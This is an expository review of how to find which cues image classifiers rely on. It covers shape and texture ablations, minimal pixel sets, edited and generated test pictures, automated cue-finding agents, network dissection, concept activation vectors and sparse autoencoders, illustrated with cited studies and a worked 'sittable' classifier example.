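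Burgert and colleagues also argue that tests in which cues conflict don't measure which cues a network needs for ordinary pictures. A network may classify by texture when texture and shape disagree and still need shape to recognise a normal photograph. To measure this need, they weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting pictures into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape, such as the form of a wheel or an ear. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey.

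Twenty people and several networks classified 800 ImageNet pictures into 16 everyday categories. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose its category from written names. The table gives accuracy as a share of what each achieved on unaltered pictures.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
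| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the images were divided into pieces small enough to break up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape. Their scoring rule, which required a probability above 0.5, exaggerates the loss somewhat. When they counted the highest-scoring class instead, accuracy on the divided images was 36%, and the order of the cues stayed the same.

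Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. To test their effect, the researchers drew the edges from a shuffled picture over the intact one. With an eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy when only the lines were added, and 7% when the pieces were shuffled. The broken arrangement therefore matters, but a substantial part of the loss may come from the edges. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so the two effects are hard to separate completely.

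The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so comparing them shows how much training alone can change a network's reliance on cues. The modern procedure is longer and uses more augmentation, which means altering training pictures at random while keeping their labels. If some pictures lose their colour or a patch of the object, for example, a network that depends on that cue makes more mistakes, and training then favours other cues. EfficientNet also had an elaborate training procedure but remained as sensitive to local shape as the standard ResNet-50, so architecture may still play a part. Burgert and colleagues add that some augmentations resemble their tests, which could make networks look less dependent on a cue than they are.

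Augmentation can also increase a network's reliance on the wrong cue. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, made the UrbanCars network almost three times as sensitive to misleading backgrounds.

### Replies from 2026

Two later studies disagree about the standard networks. One of them, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), supports the criticism of the 2019 pictures. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, their top answer named the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21%. The original scoring considered only a small set of categories and measured the share of a network's correct answers that named the shape rather than the texture. A network that recognised 8% of shapes and 2% of textures would therefore get the same score as one that recognised 80% and 20%. People also had trouble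 with the textures. Their agreement was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new pictures that present shape and texture separately, from ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. A ResNet-50's texture preference fell from 0.77 on the old pictures to 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. This is evidence that the network can use both cues when they are clear. But the researchers chose the classes so that each cue would be easy to recognise, so the result is weaker evidence about which cue the network uses for an ordinary object that has both.

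Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply directly to Burgert and colleagues. Their objection is that shuffling may simply remove more useful information than smoothing does, in which case a larger loss of accuracy need not mean a greater reliance on shape. They try to measure the damage independently of the networks. For each set of pictures, they compute J, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them, using fixed measurements of patterns and colours. The damage done by an alteration is

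1 − J(altered) / J(original).

When blurring and warping damaged the images equally by this measure, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape after all.

The objection is sound, but the new result does not settle the question. Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations, using a blur that weakens edges more than the earlier filter did and a smooth distortion in place of shuffling. Even before the alterations were matched for damage, four of the five networks lost more from blurring than from distortion at one ordinary setting of each. The reversal therefore comes partly from the choice of alterations and partly from the matching. The researchers also fitted the damage measure to the same 800 pictures with up to 512 components, so some of the separation it detects may be specific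 to those pictures. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks, pictures and measurements they used.

The studies disagree partly about what counts as texture. Fur, the edge of an ear and the spokes of a wheel all contain fine detail, and no filter removes one kind of detail without affecting the rest. The studies agree better on how far training can change a network's use of cues. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 and found that those whose training disrupted textures or rewarded shape had a stronger preference for shape.

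### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

If the pictures and labels largely determine which cues a network uses, the same architecture should use different cues for different subjects. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on fifteen collections, five each of everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy most on photographs. Medical classifiers depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Classifiers of satellite and aerial images were the most sensitive to losing texture, and also lost accuracy without colour. Their sensitivity to texture makes sense, since fields and residential areas have repeated patterns but no characteristic outline.

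Within ImageNet, a standard network relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the classes, but it relied unusually little on local shape for classes such as "zebra", "spider's web" and "stone wall". A network trained to recognise seats may therefore use different cues for a stone wall than for a chair.

Burgert and colleagues used the same architecture and basic augmentation for all fifteen collections, so neither can explain the contrast. Other things varied, including the number of training passes and, in some cases, the picture size. In the main comparison, the networks for photographs had already trained on ImageNet, while the others started from random weights. Networks trained on photographs from scratch also relied strongly on shape, so the earlier training was not the source of that reliance. ImageNet training did have some effect, because satellite classifiers that started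 from it lost up to 20% less when texture or colour was removed.

Jiang and colleagues' objection about unequal damage also applies here. Smoothing probably removes more of what distinguishes a field from a meadow than of what distinguishes a dog from a car. A network has good reason to use texture where texture separates the classes, so for a designer this is not entirely a flaw. But we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the effect comes from the pictures and how much from the list of classes, because both changed together.

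Hermann and Lampinen took images from a single pool in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained networks of the same design, each to identify one of these properties. Training made the labelled property easier to recover from the network's activations, unless it was already perfectly recoverable. It made the other two harder to recover but did not eliminate them.

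## Testing a learned category with chosen images

Anyone who can run a classifier can investigate its effective category without seeing its training data or weights. The tester writes down the rules the classifier might be following, collects discriminating examples for them, and compares the classifier's outputs with those each rule predicts.

### A test with four kinds of picture

In this invented example, a designer has trained a classifier to recognise "sittable" things but suspects that it recognises chairs. She considers four rules it might be following: accept chairs, accept whatever a person can sit on, accept only things that are both, or accept anything that is either. She collects 200 pictures for each combination of the two properties, including chairs that no one can sit on, such as broken or dolls'-house chairs, and other things that people can sit on, such as walls and steps.

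| Pictures | Chair rule accepts | Sitting rule accepts | "Both" rule accepts | "Either" rule accepts | Classifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs a person can sit on | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Chairs a person cannot sit on | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| Other things a person can sit on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 12% |
| Other things a person cannot sit on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

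The classifier gives the same answer as the chair rule for 94% of the 800 pictures, the "either" rule for 75%, the "both" rule for 73% and the sitting rule for 54%.

The designer can also estimate how much each property contributes. Being a chair raises the acceptance rate from 12% to 98% among sittable things and from 2% to 91% among things that aren't sittable, an average increase of 87.5 percentage points. Being sittable raises the rate by 7 points among chairs and 10 points among other things, an average of 8.5.

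If the true acceptance rate is p, the rate observed in n pictures has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With 200 pictures in each row, the standard errors are 1.0, 2.0, 2.3 and 1.0 points. The standard error of each average effect is half the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.7 points. The 95% ranges are about 84 to 91 points for the effect of being a chair and 5 to 12 points for the effect of being sittable. The smaller effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 7 and 10 points is well within sampling error. These calculations assume that the 200 pictures in each row are independent; twenty photographs of each of ten chairs would provide much less information.

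The test cannot rule out a cue that accompanies chairs in all 800 pictures. If every chair has a backrest and nothing else does, a classifier that recognises backrests would produce the same results. To tell the two apart, the designer would need stools without backrests and benches with them, and each further property doubles the number of combinations. The 8.5 points may also have little to do with sitting, because a chair with a missing leg looks less like a typical chair. The sampling error applies only to new pictures from the same sources, so if all the chairs came from furniture catalogues, the classifier might treat chairs in cluttered kitchens differently.

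Acceptance rates can also miss a cue that the classifier uses. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight added cues, such as a coloured border, that usually agreed with the label. Changing one cue at a time rarely changed an answer, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed answers revealed none of the cues in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the network's scores revealed all eight. In Alavi's simplified mathematical model, each cue adds a fixed amount s to the total score or subtracts it. Reversing one of eight agreeing cues lowers their total from 8s to 6s, which leaves the answer the same. A designer who has access to the scores should therefore compare them as well as the acceptance rates.

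### The smallest set of pixels that keeps the prediction

The four-row test needs a list of candidate rules. One way to find candidates is to remove as much of a picture as possible without changing the classifier's answer. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, look for a minimal set of pixels S such that

f(x_S) ≥ τ,

where x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S replaced by the average value over all images, f is the probability that the network gives to its original answer, and τ is a chosen threshold, such as 0.99.

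The search starts with the whole picture. At each step, it tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, then permanently masks the one whose masking lowers the probability least. The pixels that last longest form the set. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so a complete search runs the network about half a million times. For the larger ImageNet pictures, the researchers used the gradient of the probability to rank all the pixels at once, and masked many at each step.

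On CIFAR-10, three kinds of convolutional network needed on average less than 5% of the pixels to classify a picture with 99% confidence. A ResNet-20 scored 92.5% on test pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels, the same as on whole pictures, but only 10%, which is chance, when the 5% was picked at random. Four people who saw a sample of the reduced pictures classified only 19% correctly. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed on average 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence, and many of these lay near the border of the picture. For a pizza, the pixels followed the plate and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were sky.

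Carter and colleagues then trained new networks using only the reduced pictures, and these reached about 92.5% accuracy on reduced CIFAR-10 test pictures. On ImageNet, with 10% of the pixels, they reached 71.4%, compared with about 77% for the original network on whole pictures. The researchers conclude that the remaining pixels contain regularities that people do not notice but that are real features of the two datasets.

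However, the choice of pixels may reveal the class. The original network processed the whole picture, and the search kept whichever pixels preserved its classification, so the positions of those pixels can carry information that their colours do not. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on masks that showed only which pixels had been selected, not their colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for whole pictures. This shows that pixel positions can carry enough information to explain most of a network's accuracy, but the masks came from other ways of ranking pixels, so the result does not measure how much the positions revealed in the 2021 study.

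Masked pictures are also unlike anything the network normally receives. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that blacking out random patches pushed a ResNet-50 towards unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". With a quarter of the picture hidden, its answers were mostly unrelated to what remained visible. Vision transformers can process a picture with patches removed rather than blacked out, and the one they tested kept giving reasonable answers. Retraining the ResNet on partly masked pictures also reduced the problem. If a network classifies a nearly blank image as a pizza, that image belongs to its effective category for "pizza", but the result is weak evidence about how the network classifies whole photographs.

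Even without these problems, a set of pixels that is sufficient for an answer may not be the evidence the network normally uses. *Overinterpretation* also reports that one ResNet-18 classified its own 5% sets with 94.8% accuracy, while a second copy, trained from another random start, classified them with 25.8% accuracy. A single picture can also contain several sufficient sets. For example, either the plate or the cheese may be enough for "pizza". *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) searches for all the minimal groups of regions that keep 90% of the original score when the rest of the picture is blurred.

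A small set is not a reliable sign that a network uses the wrong cues. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 ImageNet networks and found average set sizes from 5 to 25% of the picture. All 15 networks needed more pixels for the pictures they misclassified. Carter and colleagues had found that misclassified pictures needed fewer pixels on CIFAR-10, and had taken small sets as a sign of poor evidence. The two studies used different networks, pictures and criteria. Kelly and colleagues required only that the original answer stay in first place, however low its probability. The sets are more useful as a source of hypotheses. If the sets for a "sittable" classifier often included table edges, the designer could add tables without chairs to her test.

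### Edited and generated pictures

Editing keeps the picture whole and changes one property at a time. Some methods look for the smallest change that would alter the classifier's answer. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this as the aim of a visual counterfactual. Other methods make a change that should not affect the answer and check whether it does.

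*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automatically tests whether a classifier's answer changes when details that should not matter are altered. A captioning model first describes a test picture. A language model then rewrites one part of the caption, such as the background, an adjective or a companion object, and a filter discards rewrites that are too close in meaning to the correct label. A diffusion model, which generates pictures from text, edits the original picture to fit the new caption while preserving the rest. The tester then compares the classifier's answers for the two pictures. In one example, a ResNet-50 correctly recognised a dog sled, but its answer depended heavily on the breed of the dogs. The same procedure could test a "sittable" classifier by moving a chair from a dining room to a beach.

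A tester can also generate both pictures from scratch. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) examined a version of CLIP further trained on ImageNet. Judging by its weights, the network seemed to associate firemen with the class "fire truck". The researchers generated 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a peafowl", and the network classified all of them correctly. When they added firemen to the prompt, it classified only 5.3% of the pictures correctly and labelled 93.4% "fire truck".

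An effect this large is hard to dismiss, but the prompts changed more than one thing. A picture of firemen and a peafowl may show a smaller bird, and the generator may add equipment that the prompt did not mention. Another comparison replaced a plain photograph of a Mexican hairless dog with an image of a man in a chair reading a newspaper, with the dog in his lap. Recognition of the dog fell from 47.5% to 0.9%, and the answer "crossword" rose from 0% to 36.6%. Newspapers often contain crosswords, so some of those answers may have been reasonable.

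Editing an existing picture gives more control, but editing tools also make unintended changes. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, show that common diffusion editors subtly alter the whole picture, even outside the region being edited, and that some classifiers respond to this trace. Pasting the original pixels back outside that region removes the trace there. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) also outlines the object to be edited and requires enough change inside the outline and very little outside it. Automatic checks for visible flaws are still unreliable. The best two methods in *EditInspector* (2025) detected significant flaws with balanced accuracies of 64% and 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

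An edit may also fail to change the intended property. In Alavi's experiments, generated edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14 to 43% of those that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. A classifier whose outputs stay the same after such edits may still rely on the background.

A test can also make the opposite error, wrongly confirming a cue, when any large edit would have changed the score. Alavi tested pictures on which the classifier had been unusually confident or unusually uncertain, and such extreme scores tend to change after any edit. When the test compared edits only with minor pixel changes, it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. When Alavi used the placebos as the comparison instead, the test confirmed none of them and still confirmed all the cues from its first round. For the "sittable"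 classifier, a suitable placebo for replacing a chair with a stool would be replacing it with another chair.

### Searching large collections

Real photographs avoid the artefacts of editing. A tester can run the classifier on a large collection, sort the pictures by their score for one class, and look for pictures wrongly assigned to that class. Researchers used this method to find pictures of bird feeders that networks classified as hummingbirds.

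Nobody can look through millions of pictures, so some methods summarise them in words. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a framework for models that combine vision and language, captions every picture in a collection and extracts the things each caption mentions. It merges different names for the same thing, such as "tv" and "television", and records which things appear in which pictures. It then looks for things that the model associates with a given query. The tester does not have to guess the associations in advance, but the method can find only what the captions mention. A captioning model may write "a cosy living room" and omit the rug that the classifier responds to. The associations are also only correlations, so a classifier that accepts most pictures with rugs may be responding to the sofas that usually accompany them.

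The highest-scoring pictures are the category's extremes, so a random sample of accepted pictures is a better guide to its usual members. If a tester examines 300 pictures sampled this way and finds no dolls'-house chairs, for example, she can be about 95% confident that such chairs make up less than 1% of what the classifier accepts in that collection. Wrongly rejected pictures are harder to find, because most rejected pictures really don't show places to sit. She would have to search the rejected pictures for likely exceptions, such as those whose captions mention a wall or a step.

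A collection may also lack the pictures that would reveal a shortcut, since few people have photographed, for example, firemen with a peafowl. Păduraru and colleagues point out that methods based on a classifier's mistakes cannot find the shortcut in that case. Generated pictures can fill this gap, but a cue that matters only in scenes nobody will photograph may not be worth removing.

### Language models that propose and test cues

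Researchers have also combined these methods in systems where a language model chooses the hypotheses and the pictures. One such system, MAIA, appeared in 2024. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) extends MAIA's approach in SAIA, a system that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and also checks its own conclusions. SAIA can retrieve the 15 ImageNet pictures that score highest for a class, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and get the classifier's scores for them. From these experiments it writes a conclusion, for example that a classifier recognises teddy bears mainly in educational settings. A separate copy of the language model then writes prompts for pictures that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. If the two groups' scores do not differ enough, SAIA revises its conclusion and runs more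 experiments. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

To test SAIA, the researchers built 130 recognition systems with known cues. Each combined an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score when, for example, a bird was not on a beach. SAIA's conclusions predicted the scores of new pictures better than the conclusions of earlier automated methods did, and they improved over successive rounds. When a language model compared the conclusions with the true cue, it chose SAIA's as the better match about 60% of the time where the cue had a strong effect, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no preference.

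Ten other systems each relied on two cues. When a high score required both cues, SAIA found both in four of five systems. When either cue was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. One bench detector gave high scores to benches that were wooden or on a beach, but SAIA concluded that the detector preferred traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. This weakness matters for functional categories because a classifier of places to sit might accept anything with a backrest or a cushion, and SAIA might find only one of those cues.

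SAIA's results also depend on its tools and on the associations its language model has learned. It did less well when the planted cue reversed a common association, as in a tie detector that responded more strongly to ties worn by women. When the researchers made half of the image-generation requests fail, SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. It produced plausible findings about existing models, such as that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds. New pictures supported these findings, but they can't show how many cues SAIA missed, because nobody knows all the cues these models use.

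Alavi's system captions pictures that the classifier gets wrong or has difficulty with, along with others that it classifies correctly and confidently. A language model uses the differences between the two groups to suggest what context the classifier relies on, such as water in the background, and the system tests these hypotheses by editing pictures. On the UrbanCars pictures, it identified both the background and the companion object. Across five datasets, the system had four successes under a lenient keyword rule and two under a strict one, with both rules fixed in advance. The difference arose mostly because the strict rule rejected plurals. The system can also work without labels, by starting from pictures on which the classifier has low confidence or two separately trained copies disagree. In all nine runs that used exact edits, this confirmed the same edits as the version with labels.

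In those runs, however, the language model only had to match each hypothesis to one of a few edits, such as swapping the background. The benchmark's designers had already supplied an edit for every planted cue. No such list exists for a new classifier, so the system has to rely on generated edits, which often left the background unchanged.

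## Reading concepts from a network's internal activations

Tests of a classifier's outputs cannot separate two cues that occur together in every test picture. A researcher with access to the network's activations can look for each cue there, but three findings are easily confused. A concept can be decoded if a second program can recover it from the activations. A unit responds to a concept if it is more active when the concept is present. The classifier's decision depends on a concept if changing only the activations that carry it changes the class scores.

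Successful decoding is the weakest of these findings, because the activations might distinguish wooden chairs from metal ones even if the classifier gives both the same score. Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour from untrained networks.

### Network dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) look for units in a trained convolutional network that respond to concepts. They use Broden, a collection of labelled pictures that covers 1,197 scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. People outlined most of the objects and parts pixel by pixel.

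Each unit produces a coarse map of how active it is at each position in a picture. For unit k, a program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It then enlarges the map to the size of the picture and marks the region M_k(x) where the unit exceeds this level. If L_c(x) is the region of picture x labelled with concept c, the unit's score for the concept is

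IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over the pictures. This is the intersection over union. If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the outlined chairs cover 3,000 and the two share 500, the score is 500/3,500, or 0.14. The unit receives the label with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

The method itself limits these scores, which Freiesleben criticized as low. Since a unit's regions cover about 0.5% of the collection, a concept that fills 5% of the collection cannot score much above 0.1, even if every marked pixel lies on the concept. Human raters checked the labels more directly. In the last convolutional layer of a scene network, they accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people, but in the first layer they accepted only 37% of the method's labels. These figures cover only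 units that people had found interpretable.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether mixtures of units would match as many concepts as the units themselves. They rotated the 256 axes of one layer at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The rotation destroys no information, and a linear decoder would work exactly as well afterwards. A concept can therefore be decodable even when no single unit matches it.

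The method can find only concepts that somebody has labelled. Räz compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, which says that the best of several explanations may be false if the true one is not among them. Broden has labels for chairs but no category for uses, so a unit that responded to every place to sit might receive the label "chair".

A label also does not show how often the unit is active for other things. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measured this for a scene classifier whose units had been named using a different method.

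| Unit's label | Active for pictures of it | Active for other pictures | Above 40% of its maximum for other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet | 83.6% | 32.7% | 3.7% |
| Building | 89.0% | 72.3% | 12.0% |
| Central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 19.7% |
| Skyscraper (one unit) | 99.4% | 54.9% | 1.0% |
| Skyscraper (three units, all active) | 95.4% | 29.1% | 0.2% |

Strong activation, or several active units together, is much better evidence than one weakly active unit. But the paper treats these rates as the chance that a detection is wrong, and that chance also depends on how common the concept is. The buffet unit exceeds 20% of its maximum for 12.4% of pictures of other things. If one picture in a hundred shows a buffet, only about one in 13 activations above this level would come from a buffet, even if the unit passed it for every buffet.

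### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which the researcher chooses a concept and collects pictures that show it, sometimes as few as 30, along with a set of random pictures. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations that the two sets produce in one layer. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the side of the concept pictures' activations.

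Finding the vector is only decoding. The next step measures how a class score changes along it. If f(x) stands for the layer's activations and h for the rest of the network up to the class score, the sensitivity for picture x is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

This is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. A TCAV score of 0.95 for stripes and the class "zebra" would mean that a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score in 95% of zebra pictures. The TCAV score does not depend on the size of the rise, so a tiny but consistent effect counts as much as a large one.

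Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

The sensitivity is better evidence than decoding that the network depends on a concept, because it involves the later layers. But it is measured along a direction, which may represent more than the concept. When Kim and colleagues fitted a vector to pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because CEOs wear suits. A vector for "sittable" fitted to ordinary photographs of seating would probably also capture backrests and carpets. Räz notes that the method also misses any concept that a linear boundary cannot separate.

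### The choice of probe pictures

Both methods need a probe dataset, a collection of pictures with concept labels, which usually differs from the network's training data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues examined one scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Network dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on the dataset. It labeled one unit a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal, and another unit's label changed from "chair" to "horse". These units usually scored below 0.04 for the label from the other dataset, which suggests that most of them were not responding to both concepts.

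Concept activation vectors changed even more. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted vectors for 32 concepts common enough in both datasets. The vectors separated pictures well within their own dataset, with average scores of about 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. A layer has many directions that separate the same pictures, and the one a linear classifier finds depends on what else differs between the examples. A linear classifier can therefore separate the pictures well without finding the direction that the network uses.

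The researchers recommend probe pictures that resemble the training pictures. This avoids some misleading results, but it also preserves the training data's correlations. A designer who wants to separate the concept "can be sat on" from the concept "chair" has to add pictures of broken chairs and garden walls, even if these were rare in training.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that explanations often use concepts that are harder to learn than the class they explain. They trained linear classifiers to recognise Broden's concepts from a network's features, and measured accuracy with a score that adjusts for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, but one explanation of it used toilets (39.9%), showers (18.8%) and three concepts that scored lower still, including screen doors. The network seems unlikely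 to recognise bathrooms by first recognising screen doors if it is so much worse at screen doors. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the concepts had far fewer labelled pictures than the scenes. Even if the network recognises toilets poorly, they could also add some evidence for a bathroom without being the main reason for its answer.

These explanations didn't help people much either. In a study with 125 participants, people who received explanations based on eight concepts predicted the network's choice among four classes correctly 64.8% of the time. People who saw only example pictures were correct 60.0% of the time and were faster.

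### Concepts that occur together

Correlated concepts cause errors even in networks trained to recognise concepts by name. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, trained a network to predict properties of birds, such as the colour and shape of the bill. When they removed the bill from a photograph, the network still predicted these properties with high confidence, and for two of them it did so even when they removed the bird's head.

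They then generated scenes containing six kinds of shape, to control which ones occurred together. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat facets) always appeared together or not at all. On new scenes without this correlation, the network's accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. It had learned to recognise the ring and reported both shapes whenever it found one. With a full-sized training set, accuracy on the icosphere began to fall at a correlation of about 0.9. With fewer pictures, it began to fall at a lower correlation. For some pairs, such as cubes and spheres, the network learned neither shape properly.

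Removing one shape from a scene revealed the problem, and so did measuring accuracy separately on scenes that contained only one of the two shapes. A test set with the same correlation did not reveal it. Giving scenes with only one of the shapes more weight in training helped, raising accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94.

In the earlier hypothetical collection of 10,000 photographs, where the chair rule is right 99% of the time, the correlation between "chair" and "sittable" is 0.98. A concept vector for "sittable" fitted to those photographs would probably be a vector for "chair".

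### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It receives a layer's activations for many pictures, without labels, and learns to rebuild each activation vector x as a sum of directions:

x̂ = b + Σ z_k d_k, with z_k = max(0, w_k · (x − b) + β_k).

Each direction d_k has length one, and z_k measures how strongly feature k is present. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while keeping most of the z_k at zero, either with a penalty on their sum or by allowing only a fixed number to be nonzero. This produces a dictionary of thousands of features, which people usually name by looking at the pictures where each one is strongest.

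The number of active features varies a good deal. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained autoencoders on the vision transformer DINOv2. In a middle layer, an average of 552 of 6,144 features were active for each patch, and the reconstruction missed 10.5% of the variation in the activations. In a late layer, where the autoencoder had half as many features, 76 were active and the reconstruction missed 4.5%. An explanation based on these features leaves out whatever the reconstruction misses.

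The names given to features are also less certain than they look, because several properties may occur together in the pictures that activate a feature most strongly. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) describe a feature that seemed to be about pale tail feathers but could also have been about the tail's pose or about flying. When they increased the feature in the network's representation of a bird and used a decoder to turn the altered representation back into a picture, the tail became white.

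To measure whether such reconstructions help, researchers gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two new pictures activated the feature more. On one collection of bird pictures, the model was right 66.3% of the time after seeing pictures that strongly activated the feature, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding pictures with low activation raised this to 73.0%, and adding reconstructions raised it to 74.8%. Most of the improvement came from the low-activation pictures, which show what the feature ignores. The reconstructions are imperfect evidence, because when the researchers adjusted a patch feature, it moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Features that summarise the whole picture did so 87.0% of the time.

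In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with human labels instead. For each concept, such as a striped belly, they found up to three features that together were active for roughly the pictures with that label. They then used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in one property, and scored whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. For example, if adding stripes raised the share of pictures with an active "stripes" feature from 20% to 70%, that would add 0.5 to the score.

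The two measures sometimes disagreed. One common kind of autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features for each picture. On bird photographs, its features matched the labels better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but their response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more features that happen to match a label, often because they respond to something that accompanies the concept. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Untrained autoencoders scored near zero on their test with edited pictures, while an older measure, based on how similar a feature's pictures are to each other, hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

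### Removing a feature

Edited pictures can show that a feature responds to a concept, but showing that the decision depends on the feature requires intervening inside the network. A researcher removes the feature from the activations while leaving the picture unchanged, runs the later layers, and compares the class scores with and without the feature. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats features as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments.

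The effect of removing a unit has to be measured on the classes that depend on it, because overall accuracy can hide it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) removed one unit from a network with 365 scene classes. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but some classes lost much more than others. In the ski-resort experiment in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removing the 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class almost to chance, while keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 reduced it only from 81.4% to 77.7%. This is strong evidence about which units the decision depends on, but not about what those units represent.

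Such experiments need controls, because any damage to the activations may change an answer. In the aircraft study, Sharma also suppressed randomly chosen features. Sharma separately ran the network on reconstructed activations with nothing suppressed, because a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction errors can affect the scores on their own. Li and Gu and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only the chosen feature's contribution to the original activations.

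### Do the same features appear in a second training run?

If a feature belongs to the network rather than to one run of the autoencoder, a second run should find it too. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trained pairs of autoencoders on DINOv2's activations for photographs of rabbits and matched their features one to one. The average distance between matched directions was 0.433, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, argue on theoretical grounds that we should expect such differences.

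*Archetypal SAE* (2025) had proposed a remedy that requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. In Brzozowski and Chung's experiment, this reduced the distance to 0.243. But both archetypal runs started from the same directions, and with the same shared start, the distance for an ordinary autoencoder was only 0.068. The shared start is therefore enough to explain the agreement, so the result gives little evidence about whether independent runs would find the same features. The experiment on images used only rabbits, so its exact figures may not apply more widely.

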